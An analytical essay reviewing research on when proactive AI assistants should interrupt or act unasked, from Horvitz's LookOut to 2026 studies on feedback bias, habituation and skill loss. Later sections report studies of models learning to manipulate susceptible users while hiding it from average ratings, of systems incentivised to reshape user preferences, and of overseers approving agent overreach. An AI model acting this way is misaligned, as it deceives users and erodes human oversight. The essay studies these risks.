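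Starting a conversation can be a form of emotional support, since a friend who never does may seem not to care. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built *ComPeer*, a chat agent that plays a fellow student. It picks out events a user mentions, such as an exam or an illness, and plans when to ask about them. At midnight it reviews the previous day's conversations and drafts a schedule for the next day. It also sends messages about its own invented life.

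For one week, twenty-four stressed students in China used either ComPeer or a version of it that never wrote first. All of them then used ComPeer for a second week. The students reported their own stress and satisfaction, and the researchers measured engagement by counting conversations.

Students with ComPeer had about 20 conversations in the first week, compared with 11 for students whose agent waited for them to start. Twelve of those 20 were replies to ComPeer's messages, so students with ComPeer started only about 8 themselves, fewer than the other group. Average stress fell from about 24 on a 40-point scale in both groups to 19.8 with ComPeer and 17.2 with the agent that waited. The difference favoured waiting but was not significant. Since every group had an agent, the fall in stress may have had nothing to do with either version.

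Each evening, students rated how much talking to the agent relieved them, and the average rating was the same in both groups. The ratings rose over the week with ComPeer but stayed roughly flat in the other group. Ratings of ComPeer's advice also rose, but students became less convinced that it was doing all it could to help them. One said he had come to take its care for granted. Many were touched when ComPeer asked about an illness or an exam. They were less pleased when it sent news about itself. A message about lunch interrupted one student's experiment, and messages about how hard ComPeer was studying made others anxious.

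### Willing participants and interested companies

One objection is that these experiments were too short and their participants too willing. People spent 20 minutes with Chen and colleagues' assistant and 90 minutes with Yin and colleagues' suggestions. Liu and colleagues recruited only students who were interested in talking to a support agent every day, and required them to have at least one conversation a day. People who volunteer to try a new assistant may welcome interruptions that they would resent on an ordinary working day. Five students in the ComPeer study said they talked to ComPeer more at first and then less, one of them because its messages became repetitive.

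Novelty alone does not explain why people use help that the system starts. When the ComPeer study ended, the researchers left the agent running for another week without telling students whether to continue, and 16 of the 24 kept using it for between two and seven days. Short studies can also understate the benefit, because people need time to learn which suggestions deserve attention and an assistant needs time to gather information about its users. The programming experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026. Better models should produce more useful suggestions, though even a useful suggestion can break someone's concentration.

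The Deep Thought experiments are less open to this objection because they ran for a week or more and used the students' ordinary homework. The final test also measured what students could do without hints, so it did not depend on whether they had enjoyed the novelty. But the tutoring software is given the statement the student is trying to prove, and it can compare each step with those of hundreds of earlier students. A personal assistant has to infer what its user wants from her emails and calendar, and no earlier user has been in exactly the same situation.

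A further objection is that companies have their own reasons to believe in help that the system starts. People use an assistant more if it writes first, and heavier users may be more likely to keep paying, share more data or see more advertising. ComPeer nearly doubled the number of conversations compared with an agent that waited for the user, but it did not reduce stress any further. This should worry people who favour such help for the user's sake, because a company that judged its product by engagement would call that result a success. Liu and colleagues count the extra conversations as a benefit, although they also warn that users could become dependent on the agent.

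The companies' interest does not refute the argument. Companies also have a reason to limit unrequested checks, because the checks use computing power, which already restricts how often Claude Duet makes them. Most of the evidence does not come from companies. University researchers ran the Deep Thought experiments with money from the US National Science Foundation. *Need Help?* had six authors, only one of whom worked at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub sells a programming assistant.

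The conflict matters more when a company decides how often its assistant should step in, because the company can choose the measure of success. Chen and colleagues' frequent suggestions look good when measured by tests passed or suggestions opened, but poor when measured by whether people want to keep the feature. To show that its assistant steps in for the user's benefit, a company could randomly assign some users to a version that waits to be asked, then compare the two groups' missed appointments or unfinished work after several months.

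## The case for weighing benefit against interruption each time

A student programmer may welcome help when her program has just failed and resent it ten minutes later. A third view therefore holds that the system should decide at each moment whether to offer help or wait for the user to ask. It should estimate how likely she is to want help, how much the help would benefit her, and how much an unwanted interruption would disrupt her. It should step in only when the expected benefit outweighs the expected disruption. Researchers call this design mixed-initiative because either side can start.

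### Horvitz's principles and LookOut

Eric Horvitz, whose Lumiere project had inspired the Office Assistant, set out this view in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He was responding to the debate between Shneiderman and Maes, and thought designers lost something by taking either side. He argued that they should not use clever software to patch up a bad interface or give up automation that saves people real work.

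The paper lists twelve principles. Automation has to be worth more than doing the task by hand. The system should treat the user's goals as uncertain, consider what she is paying attention to, weigh benefits against harms before acting, and ask her when a question would settle an important doubt. Because the system will sometimes guess wrong, users need quick ways to start and stop the service and to correct its results, a bad guess should do little damage, and the system should attempt less when it is less sure. The remaining three principles cover polite behavior, memory of recent exchanges and continued learning.

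Horvitz illustrated the principles with LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule an appointment or see her calendar. It used a text classifier, a program that sorts texts by their wording, trained on about 500 emails about scheduling and 500 others. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit and save. If it could not work out the day, it showed the most likely week or month instead.

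Users could also switch LookOut to a manual mode, in which it acted only when they clicked its icon. They could have the icon show a red tick whenever LookOut would otherwise have stepped in. In the most sociable mode, an animated character asked its questions aloud, and if the user didn't answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz's team also found that people spent longer on long messages before they were ready to open the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them.

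### Deriving the threshold

The decision to act depends on three quantities: the probability *p* that the user wants the help, given what the system has observed; the benefit *b* to her if the system acts and she wants the help; and the loss *c* to her if it acts and she doesn't. Both *b* and *c* are measured against the system doing nothing, which is assigned a value of zero, so *b* includes any harm the help prevents.

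If the system acts, it brings the benefit with probability *p* and the cost with probability 1 − *p*. The expected value of acting is therefore *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*. Acting beats silence when this is above zero:

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*

*pb* + *pc* > *c*

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

The last line gives the action threshold, which depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the system should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above 50 per cent. If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. An assistant could therefore be right to mention a calendar clash but wrong to email the dentist at the same modest probability.

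The threshold also changes with the situation. Horvitz's examples include a user absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold because an unwanted action is more disruptive, and a user in a hurry, which lowers it because the user loses more by going without help. Doctors use the same calculation to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the version by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, in which treatment takes the place of the system's action.

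In these terms, people who want assistants to wait and people who want them to step in disagree mainly about *b* and *c*. The first group thinks *c* is large, and the second thinks it is usually small compared with *b*. Under Horvitz's approach, each group can be right about some people and some moments.

### Asking first

A system can also ask before it acts. Suppose, for illustration, that acting is worth +10 if the user wants the help and −6 if she does not, while asking is worth +7 if she wants it and −1 if she does not. Asking is worth less than acting when she wants the help, because she has to stop and answer, but it does less harm when she does not.

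The expected value of asking is 7*p* − (1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 1, which is above zero when *p* is above 0.125. The expected value of acting is 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 16*p* − 6, which is higher than the value of asking when *p* is above 0.625. The system should therefore stay silent below 0.125, ask between 0.125 and 0.625, and act above 0.625.

| Probability that she wants help | Value of silence | Value of asking | Value of acting | Best choice |
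|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −0.6 | −5.2 | Stay silent |
| 30% | 0 | 1.4 | −1.2 | Ask |
| 60% | 0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | Ask |
| 70% | 0 | 4.6 | 5.2 | Act |
| 90% | 0 | 6.2 | 8.4 | Act |

If the system could not ask, it would act whenever the probability that the user wants help was above 6/16, or 37.5 per cent. With the option to ask, it therefore acts on its own less often but interrupts the user more often. At a probability of 15 per cent it would ask, even though 17 out of 20 such questions would be unwanted.

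The result depends on the penalties chosen. If the penalty for an unwanted question were more than 4.2 points instead of 1, asking would never be the best choice, and the system should go straight from silence to action once it was 37.5 per cent sure. Harari and Amir's participants felt about as threatened by an offer as by a finished draft, which suggests that penalties of 1 for asking and 6 for acting may exaggerate the difference in how the two feel. But feelings are only part of the harm. If the penalty for an unwanted email to the dentist were 30 points instead of 6, the system should keep asking until it was about 91 per cent sure.

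Users of Maes's mail agent already set two thresholds of this kind directly, one for suggesting and one for acting. LookOut's users could do the same, or they could state how good or bad each outcome would be and let the software calculate the thresholds. Horvitz points out that a threshold set directly still implies a judgement about how good or bad the outcomes are. In a system that cannot ask the user first, for example, a threshold of 95 per cent implies that an unwanted action is 19 times as bad as a wanted one is good.

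Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Proactive Service Agents* that a question has no informational value if no possible answer would change what the system does next. Dong, Hu and colleagues propose in *Value of Information* that agents weigh the expected gain from each question against the mental effort of answering it. They argue that fixed confidence thresholds need separate tuning for every task, and that other existing methods ignore the stakes of a decision.

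### Waiting and permission

A system that says nothing now can still speak later, perhaps with better information, and setting the value of silence at zero ignores this advantage. Tang and colleagues include it, so in their model the system should sometimes wait even when acting would do more good than harm. If the assistant finds the dentist clash while the user is on the phone, waiting until after the call to mention it does almost no harm. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, tested a version of this called bounded deferral, in which the system may hold a message back only for a limited time. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) builds on Horvitz's account of timing and adds further options, such as monitoring a situation or escalating it.

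Tang and colleagues also treat permission as a limit that no benefit can outweigh. The system first rules out every action that the user has not authorised or that carries too high a risk of severe harm, then compares the rest. Its record of what she has authorised changes only when she verifiably gives or withdraws consent. The system cannot infer permission from her acceptance of earlier suggestions. Without such a limit, the rule could justify reading someone's private messages whenever the expected benefit was high enough. A Muse user might find a reminder to answer her sister useful, but that would not entitle the agent to read her Signal notifications.

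### A survey revives the rule

Always-on assistants such as smart glasses have revived the question. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's 2026 survey, starts from the same rule, that an assistant should intervene only if the expected benefit of acting outweighs the expected disruption. It sorts the research into five layers, called signals, decision, action, memory and evaluation. In the dentist example, the email and the calendar supply the signals, and the decision is whether to raise the clash now. The action is the message, memory is what the assistant already knows about the user, and evaluation is finding out whether the message helped her.

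An describes two bodies of work that rarely cite each other. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers carefully modelled the downsides of interruption, but their software could do little once it had interrupted. LookOut could prepare an appointment, whereas a current agent might also negotiate a new time with the dentist. Since 2024, researchers have had capable agents but have considered the downsides separately. Some penalise false alarms, while others consider mental load, breaches of social norms or computing power. An found no work that combines these factors.

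Some recent designs explicitly weigh the benefit of helping against the disruption of interrupting. *PRISM* (2026) describes an agent that uses decision theory to choose when to intervene. On a standard benchmark, the agent raised about 23 per cent fewer false alarms than strong alternatives. Google Labs says a proactive agent should deliberately decide when to stay silent, because interrupting developers who are concentrating disrupts their work.

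An considers evaluation the main obstacle. He contrasts personal assistants with health apps, which can already learn when to intervene. In a micro-randomised trial, an app repeatedly decides at random whether to send a prompt, and researchers compare what people do shortly afterwards with and without one. This works because they can measure a validated short-term outcome, such as physical activity. Open-world assistance, meaning help with whatever comes up in a person's day, has no equivalent. Developers could use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, but they have no shared, validated outcome to reward.

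*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) warns against treating every accepted suggestion as evidence of benefit or every dismissal as a permanent preference. Software can easily record acceptance, which makes it a tempting substitute for measuring benefit. But someone might accept a new dentist appointment that the assistant suggests and later find that it clashes with a school play.

An proposes a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, that includes an explicit penalty for interruption. In a trial on labels covering 131.5 hours, the policies he compared received different scores. That is a necessary first step, but a difference in scores may not show which policy is better for people.

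### Whose estimate counts

The rule's results depend on who sets the values for benefit and interruption. A company that profits from engagement could assign a high benefit to every message and still follow the rule. Horvitz proposes taking the values from the user, and he and his colleagues at Microsoft developed several ways to do so.

In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible measured the cost of an interruption by what people would pay to avoid it. Participants watched videos of themselves at work, marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost, and put a dollar value on each level for phone calls and different kinds of alerts. They then trained software to predict these levels from computer activity, the person's calendar, and sounds and images from the office.

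A later system, *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004), replaced the videos with a pop-up that periodically asked people whether they were busy, no more often than they allowed. One participant put the cost of an interruption at a dollar when busy and nothing when free. If the system estimated a 70 per cent chance that this person was busy, the expected cost was 70 cents, so a message worth 50 cents should wait. Four people at Microsoft used BusyBody for several weeks, and its predictions matched between 70 and 87 per cent of the answers held back for testing. They found the pop-ups themselves somewhat annoying.

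Both systems measured the burden of interruption, which people can judge from experience. The benefit is harder to judge because they have not yet seen the help. *Knowing Isn’t Understanding* (2026) argues that people may not know what they are missing, so a system cannot take their stated goals as complete. The patient with interacting medicines would see no value in a warning until she received it. The paper does not conclude that systems should raise everything they find, since that could overwhelm or mislead people.

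Defenders of the rule can reply that a system should then estimate the benefit on her behalf, as a doctor would. The comparison with medicine gives this reply only limited support. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that doctors still have no agreed method for setting treatment thresholds, although Pauker and Kassirer described such thresholds in 1975, and that the thresholds vary with the weight individual clinicians and patients give each risk. A better reply is that every trigger contains such a judgement. Clippy's trigger rested on the assumption that the offer was worth the interruption, and under the rule Microsoft would at least have had to state that assumption.

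Weighing benefit against interruption is harder in groups because an interruption affects everyone present. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on real group conversations, in which the participants judged when an AI should have spoken. The benchmark allows several acceptable moments and treats lasting disagreement as variation instead of error. If one member wants an answer and another wants quiet, the rule needs a way to combine their interests, which expected value alone does not provide.

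### Over what period

Interruptions that are each worthwhile on their own can still be too many together. In the worked example, a question with a 20 per cent chance of being wanted has an expected value of +0.6, so the system should ask it. But after fifty such questions, most of them unwanted, the user may stop reading any, including one about her medicines. Help can also cause problems later, such as the hard-to-maintain code that some Codellaborator users feared.

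Defenders answer that the calculation should include these later effects. *A Cognitive Framework for Timely AI Communication* describes a system that estimates how well the user would do alone, then weighs the likely improvement against the risk that she will pay less attention to it in future. The system did better than a policy of always helping. Tang and colleagues add long-term benefits that the user endorses to the calculation, and limit the total burden of interruptions over time. They also warn developers not to maximise trust, engagement or acceptance automatically, since none of these is the same as benefit.

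Someone still has to decide how much later effects count. Many models multiply each later effect by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, an effect ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value. If each step lasts a day, effects a week away still get considerable weight, but if each step lasts a minute, effects a day away get almost none. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) notes that researchers in mobile health have little guidance on choosing this factor.

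Even the health apps that An takes as a model have not solved this problem. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) observes that they often reward short-term behaviour, which may or may not lead to lasting health. People can also find repeated messages a burden, or get used to them and stop responding. A validated short-term outcome would make it easier to compare assistants, but developers would still have to check whether their users were better off months later.

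### Who notices when the estimates are wrong

Suppose the assistant in the worked example estimates a 70 per cent chance that the user wants help, when the true figure is 40 per cent. It acts and gains an average of 0.4 points, when asking would have gained 2.2. Nothing in the calculation reveals the error. If the assistant stays silent too often, nobody may notice, because it gets feedback only when it steps in.

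LookOut partly addressed this problem by recording whether users opened the calendar themselves soon after reading a message, so it could learn from cases where it should have offered help but didn't. Its red tick also let users check whether they agreed with its decisions before they allowed it to interrupt. But LookOut could learn from its missed chances to help only when people noticed the need and did the task themselves. Someone who overlooks the dentist clash never opens the calendar, so LookOut would learn that such messages do not call for help.

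In *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling*, Kapoor and Horvitz extended BusyBody so that it kept asking people about their state after the initial training. It weighed the burden of each question against the long-term value of better predictions. An assistant could use the same method to check whether it was right to stay silent in some cases, though users could report only the needs they knew about. Random trials could uncover other needs by comparing what happens after an assistant speaks with what happens after it stays silent. Tang and colleagues would allow such experiments only where they are ethical and safe, which probably rules out withholding a warning about medicines.

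Another answer is to make the system cautious while its estimates remain unreliable. Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, including Horvitz, found in *Great! The Next Step Is* (2026) that current models too often judged a step in a physical task complete before the person had finished it. They suggest that an assistant should by default step in only when several signals agree, for instance when the camera shows a finished step, the person is not speaking and enough time has passed. This would prevent some premature instructions but leave more people waiting for help they wanted. By Horvitz's rule, this caution is justified only where premature help does more harm than the delay.

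## The argument that learned preferences push systems toward intervention

An assistant that starts out cautious may not stay that way if it keeps learning from its users. The argument that such learning leads to a drift toward intervention, in which the system steps in more or asks less, has five steps:

1. People rate well-timed unrequested help highly, so the system learns to give more of it.
2. The system gets feedback only when it steps in, so it cannot tell a silence that the user wanted from one that left her without help.
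3. People get used to the help and object less, which the system treats as evidence that unwanted help does little harm.
4. People who rely on the help lose practice or change their tastes, so they need or want more of it.
5. The company sees what people accept and makes that the default for everyone.

The argument combines results from different people, tasks and systems. Researchers have observed people scrutinising AI agents' work less over time and have measured worse unaided performance after AI help, and one team has built an agent that checks in less often after users approve its actions. No study has followed one group of users through all five steps. Tang and colleagues compared 13 studies and datasets on proactive agents and found none that followed individual people over the long term. One classroom deployment with 1,508 students lasted a semester but was designed not to link students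 to their queries.

### What approval teaches a system

People like unrequested help only up to a point. In a study by Chen and colleagues, student programmers mostly welcomed occasional suggestions but not frequent ones. A system that learned accurately from such ratings would stop well short of constant intervention.

Early ratings can mislead, however. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long study of chatbots that sought or avoided a personal relationship with the user. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking version more engaging by 11 percentage points, but the appeal faded with exposure, and they never rated it as more helpful overall. The study concludes that short-term preferences, which developers typically use for training, overestimate how much people will like such behaviour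 later. If the appeal of unrequested help also fades, training on early ratings would produce an assistant that offers it more often than people want in the long run.

Users can also rate advice before they come to regret following it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which Claude might distort their beliefs or take over their personal decisions. They gave a thumbs-up much less often than average when they had already acted on Claude's advice, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, and regretted it.

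That pattern does not necessarily carry over into training. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a preference model, a program developers use in training assistants to predict which responses people will prefer. Choosing the model's top-rated response from up to 32 candidates did not substantially change the share of responses that took too much control away from the user. The users in these conversations had asked for help, so the study concerns approval in general rather than approval of unrequested help.

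### What silence leaves out

Because feedback is selective, an assistant that doesn't mention the dentist clash learns nothing from staying silent. Tang and colleagues point out that the old version of a system also determines what feedback the new version can learn from. For example, if the old version mentioned only calendar clashes, it collected no evidence about medicines for the new version to use.

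Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving more weight to rare choices. For each recorded moment, they divide the new version's probability of doing what the old version did by the old version's probability of doing it, then multiply the outcome by the result. The average over all moments estimates how well the new version would perform. Suppose the old version mentioned a certain kind of clash 10 per cent of the time, at random, and the new one would mention it 50 per cent of the time. Each moment when the old version spoke then counts five times. If the old version never mentioned such clashes, the records contain no cases to reweight. The method also needs an outcome for moments when the system stayed silent, such as whether the user reached her appointment.

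Feedback that is missing at random causes much less trouble than feedback that is missing systematically. In *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants* (2026), researchers deleted three-quarters of the feedback at random, and their method still timed its interactions better than a rival method that had all of it. But random deletion leaves a fair sample of every kind of moment, whereas an assistant in use systematically lacks feedback on the times it stayed silent.

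Whether selective feedback pushes a system toward intervention depends largely on what the developer rewards. Suppose an assistant has 100 chances to speak in a month. The user would accept help 90 per cent of the time in 20 clear cases and 30 per cent of the time in the other 80, which are doubtful.

| When the assistant speaks | Accepted | Dismissed | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the clear cases | 18 | 2 | 90% |
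| Every time | 42 | 58 | 42% |

An assistant rewarded for the number of acceptances learns to speak every time, while one rewarded for its acceptance rate learns to speak only in the clear cases, leaving the user without help on 24 occasions when she would have accepted it. Tang and colleagues warn of the second outcome, arguing that a system rewarded for visible acceptance will favour the easy moments and may overlook people who would benefit. Subtracting dismissals from acceptances also favours restraint here, because speaking only in the clear cases scores 16 and speaking every time scores −16.

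### When people stop objecting

Dismissals restrain an assistant only while people keep making them. In the earlier worked example, acting scored +10 points if the user wanted the action and −6 if she did not, while asking scored +7 or −1 in the same two cases, so the assistant should act without asking only when it is more than 62.5 per cent sure that she wants the action.

Now suppose the assistant learns the penalty for an unwanted action from complaints, and sets it at ten times the share of unwanted actions that the user complains about. At first she complains about six in ten, so the penalty is 6. A few months later she complains about two in ten and quietly reverses the rest herself, so the penalty falls to 2. If *p* is the probability that she wants the action and *c* is the learned penalty, acting beats asking when:

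10*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 7*p* − (1 − *p*)

(*c* + 2)*p* > *c* − 1

*p* > (*c* − 1)/(*c* + 2)

| Learned penalty for an unwanted action | Assistant asks between | Assistant acts without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.5% and 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 12.5% and 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% and 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 12.5% and 25% | 25% |

If the penalty for an unwanted action fell below about 1.4, the assistant would never ask. The threshold for asking stays at 12.5 per cent only because the penalty for an unwanted question has not changed. If the user also stopped objecting to questions, and both penalties fell by two-thirds, the assistant would start asking at about 5 per cent and acting at about 36 per cent. It would then interrupt her more often and consult her less often before acting.

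When there is a 30 per cent chance that she wants an action, the assistant would originally have asked first. With the learned penalty of 2, it acts, because it calculates an expected value of 1.6 points for acting and 1.4 for asking. If an unwanted action still does her 6 points of harm, acting leaves her 1.2 points worse off on average, and seven in ten of these actions are unwanted. The lower threshold is a mistake only if her complaints have fallen faster than the harm. If she now minds unwanted actions less, the assistant is right to adjust.

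At least one system is already designed to learn in roughly this way. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that updates a statistical model each time the developer approves or denies an action. The model uses 13 features, including the size of the change, its security sensitivity and the record of earlier approvals. Five approvals on a minor file make the agent less likely to check in about that file in later sessions, and three denials on a sensitive file make it more likely to do so.

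Shukla and colleagues built limits into Hedwig. Users can withdraw permissions that the agent has inferred, and the software enforces some prohibitions regardless of what the model has learned. In a test with invented approval histories, Hedwig checked in on 6 of 11 changes for a cautious developer and 4 of 11 for a permissive one, although an AI judge thought the permissive developer needed no check-ins. The limits therefore made Hedwig ask the permissive developer more often than that developer's history warranted. Hedwig works on tasks that a developer has assigned, so it learns when to ask before acting, not when to start helping.

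In the same test, Hedwig's rule turned on a preference for fewer check-ins when someone's approval rate was at least 90 per cent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite a 93 per cent approval rate for permission requests in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Under Hedwig's rule, someone with that ordinary approval rate would count as wanting less oversight.

A study by Salerno and colleagues suggests that repeated approvals of permission requests can have several causes. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About a third of the 107 said they had become less careful with requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. But 57 per cent said they were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or vendor from experience or reputation. Because repeated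 approvals can come from fatigue or trust, they advise designers not to treat them as stable preferences.

People also approve actions that go beyond what they asked for. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed AI agents' actions one at a time approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40 per cent. Participants who had written their own permission rules in advance approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions that still reached them for review. A system that learned from these approvals would treat much of the overreach as wanted.

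The best evidence of change over time comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between the earlier and later parts of each person's record, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenth of reviewers' experience. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about all code.

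Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern better than earned trust, because reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more code but inspect it just as closely. That inference is shaky because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on, and people reasonably check a reliable colleague's work less. Developers also updated the agents during the year. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that the code may have improved.

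### How help can change what people want

The arithmetic above assumes that the user's wishes stay the same and that the assistant misreads them. An assistant might also change those wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. Standard models use a fixed reward function to score each thing an AI system does. In the paper's framework, the scores depend on the person's state of mind at each moment, which the system's actions can alter.

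In their example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob scores the first theory at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him the theories adds up to −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead.

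The same could happen with help. Suppose a user finds unrequested drafts annoying for three weeks, scoring them −2 a week, then comes to depend on them and scores them +1 a week. Her total score rises above zero in the tenth week. A system trained to maximise her approval over two months would leave her alone, while one trained to maximise it over a year would start sending drafts.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where a person can change in only one direction. If the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change. Making the system plan less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. For example, clickbait raises engagement now but reduces the user's trust later, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose it even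 though one that looks further ahead would not.

They also compare eight ways of deciding whose scores should count, such as those of the person at the start or at the end. Each one either allows influence that seems wrong or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. The mathematics also doesn't determine which changes are bad since, as they point out, a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Someone who learns to value an assistant's reminders and someone who becomes unable to manage without them could produce identical scores.

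An agent like Hedwig, which only updates an estimate from past approvals, has no such incentive, because it does not plan for the approvals it could gain by changing the user. The incentive arises when developers train a system to maximise approval over many interactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate those who were susceptible. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else, so a company that looked only at average ratings could easily miss the manipulation.

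*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a safeguard that limits how far a person's preferences can diverge in total from how they would have developed under a baseline. It also caps the size of any single shift. For an assistant, the obvious baseline is a version that waits for requests. Nobody can observe how the same person would have changed with that version, so a company would have to estimate this from a comparison group.

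### When help reduces skill

Help can also increase the need for help by reducing practice. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person's skill *s* and the share *d* of tasks that she hands to an AI system with skill *a*, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Skill grows when she does tasks herself and decays when she delegates them. Delegation changes at the rate

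*κd*(1 − *d*)[(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

where *κ* sets how quickly she adjusts. The squared terms measure her expected error and the AI system's, so she delegates more whenever the AI system does better than she does.

If a person always delegated the same share of her tasks, her skill would settle at a single level. If the share depends on results, she ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything. In the main example, when she and the AI system both have a skill of 0.5, she recovers if she starts by delegating less than a third of her tasks and slides toward full delegation if she starts above that. When both have a skill of 0.8, the threshold falls to one task in nine. Better AI therefore makes the slide more likely, even if no company profits from it.

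The numbers are illustrative and do not predict real people's behavior. In the model, the person also chooses how much to delegate, so it does not directly describe system-initiated help. An assistant that did tasks unasked could push her over the tipping point without her deciding anything.

Experiments support the claim of lost skill better than the claim of growing reliance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, those who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of the remaining problems, compared with 74 per cent for those who had worked alone, and skipped more of them. But the way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated the gap. They corrected this in a second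 experiment with 585 participants and found a smaller gap, 71 against 77 per cent, with no significant difference in skipping.

The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the groups. All of these users received help on request, and Liu, Christian and colleagues did not test whether they later sought more help.

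*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) includes accounts of that next stage from young adults who depended on AI chatbots. One reported asking for help "before actually thinking about the solution". Such accounts suggest that the loop can happen, but they don't show how often it does.

Unrequested help does not inevitably make people worse at working alone. In Maniktala and colleagues' proof-writing experiment, students who received unrequested hints later did better without hints than students who had received them only on request. Developers can also design systems to promote learning. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) describes a method that estimates how well a person would do with and without assistance, then steers them toward situations that are hard enough to learn from while keeping their performance up. Rewarding a system only for finished tasks does not encourage this.

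### From one user's habits to everyone's default

So far, drift would affect only people who had already grown used to an assistant. But the company might notice that users approve nearly every request and change the default so that the assistant acts unless they object, rather than asking first. That would extend the drift to people who had not yet grown used to an assistant.

Usage would then appear to support the new setting. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users never open the settings, and the other 200 split evenly between an assistant that asks and one that acts. Changing the default from asking to acting would raise the share of users with the assistant that acts from 10 to 90 per cent, although nobody's preferences have changed. Tang and colleagues also warn that persuasive defaults can produce a high acceptance rate.

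This part of the argument is the least documented. OpenAI's workplace default for dots changed only who could create one. Companies can respond to annoyance as well as approval, and Microsoft moved away from intervention when it turned the Office Assistant off by default.

### Why a system may become too timid

Selective feedback can also make a system step in too rarely, because it learns from dismissals when it interrupts unnecessarily but gets no correction when staying silent does harm. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deep Personalization* that a system trained only on acceptances and rejections may intervene less and less, and so receive less and less feedback.

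Shao and colleagues built a desktop assistant called Coco to avoid this. It reviews the times it stayed silent for signs that the user needed help, such as repeating the same operation, getting stuck or turning to an AI tool. When it finds them, it treats the silence as a mistake and adjusts. They tested the method on recorded computer sessions, using an AI model to play four types of user and decide when help was welcome.

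With the smallest of three language models, adaptation raised the share of needs that Coco detected from 17 to 49 per cent. The false-alarm rate, or how often it stepped in when no help was needed, rose from 5 to 25 per cent. The share of its offers that the simulated users wanted also rose, from 42 to 48 per cent, so Coco was not just making more offers at random. Most of the increase in offers corrected an assistant that had been nearly silent, rather than gradually lowering a sensible threshold for stepping in.

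The benefits were uneven, however. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed needs and unwanted offers, the score for the simulated user who wanted the most automation improved from 0.04 to 0.52. The score for the user who wanted help only when stuck stayed at 0.39. This fix for systems that offer too little help may therefore suit people who want a lot of help better than people who want little.

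Ten people then used Coco for a week, and a similar score rose from 0.20 to 0.52. On the first day, six of them received no suggestions they found helpful. The study counted a missed need only when someone asked Coco for help, so it could not detect needs that people overlooked. Coco could also learn not to intervene. On one researcher's computer, it learned to help while the researcher was filling in unfinished parts of a document and to stay silent while they were scrolling through it.

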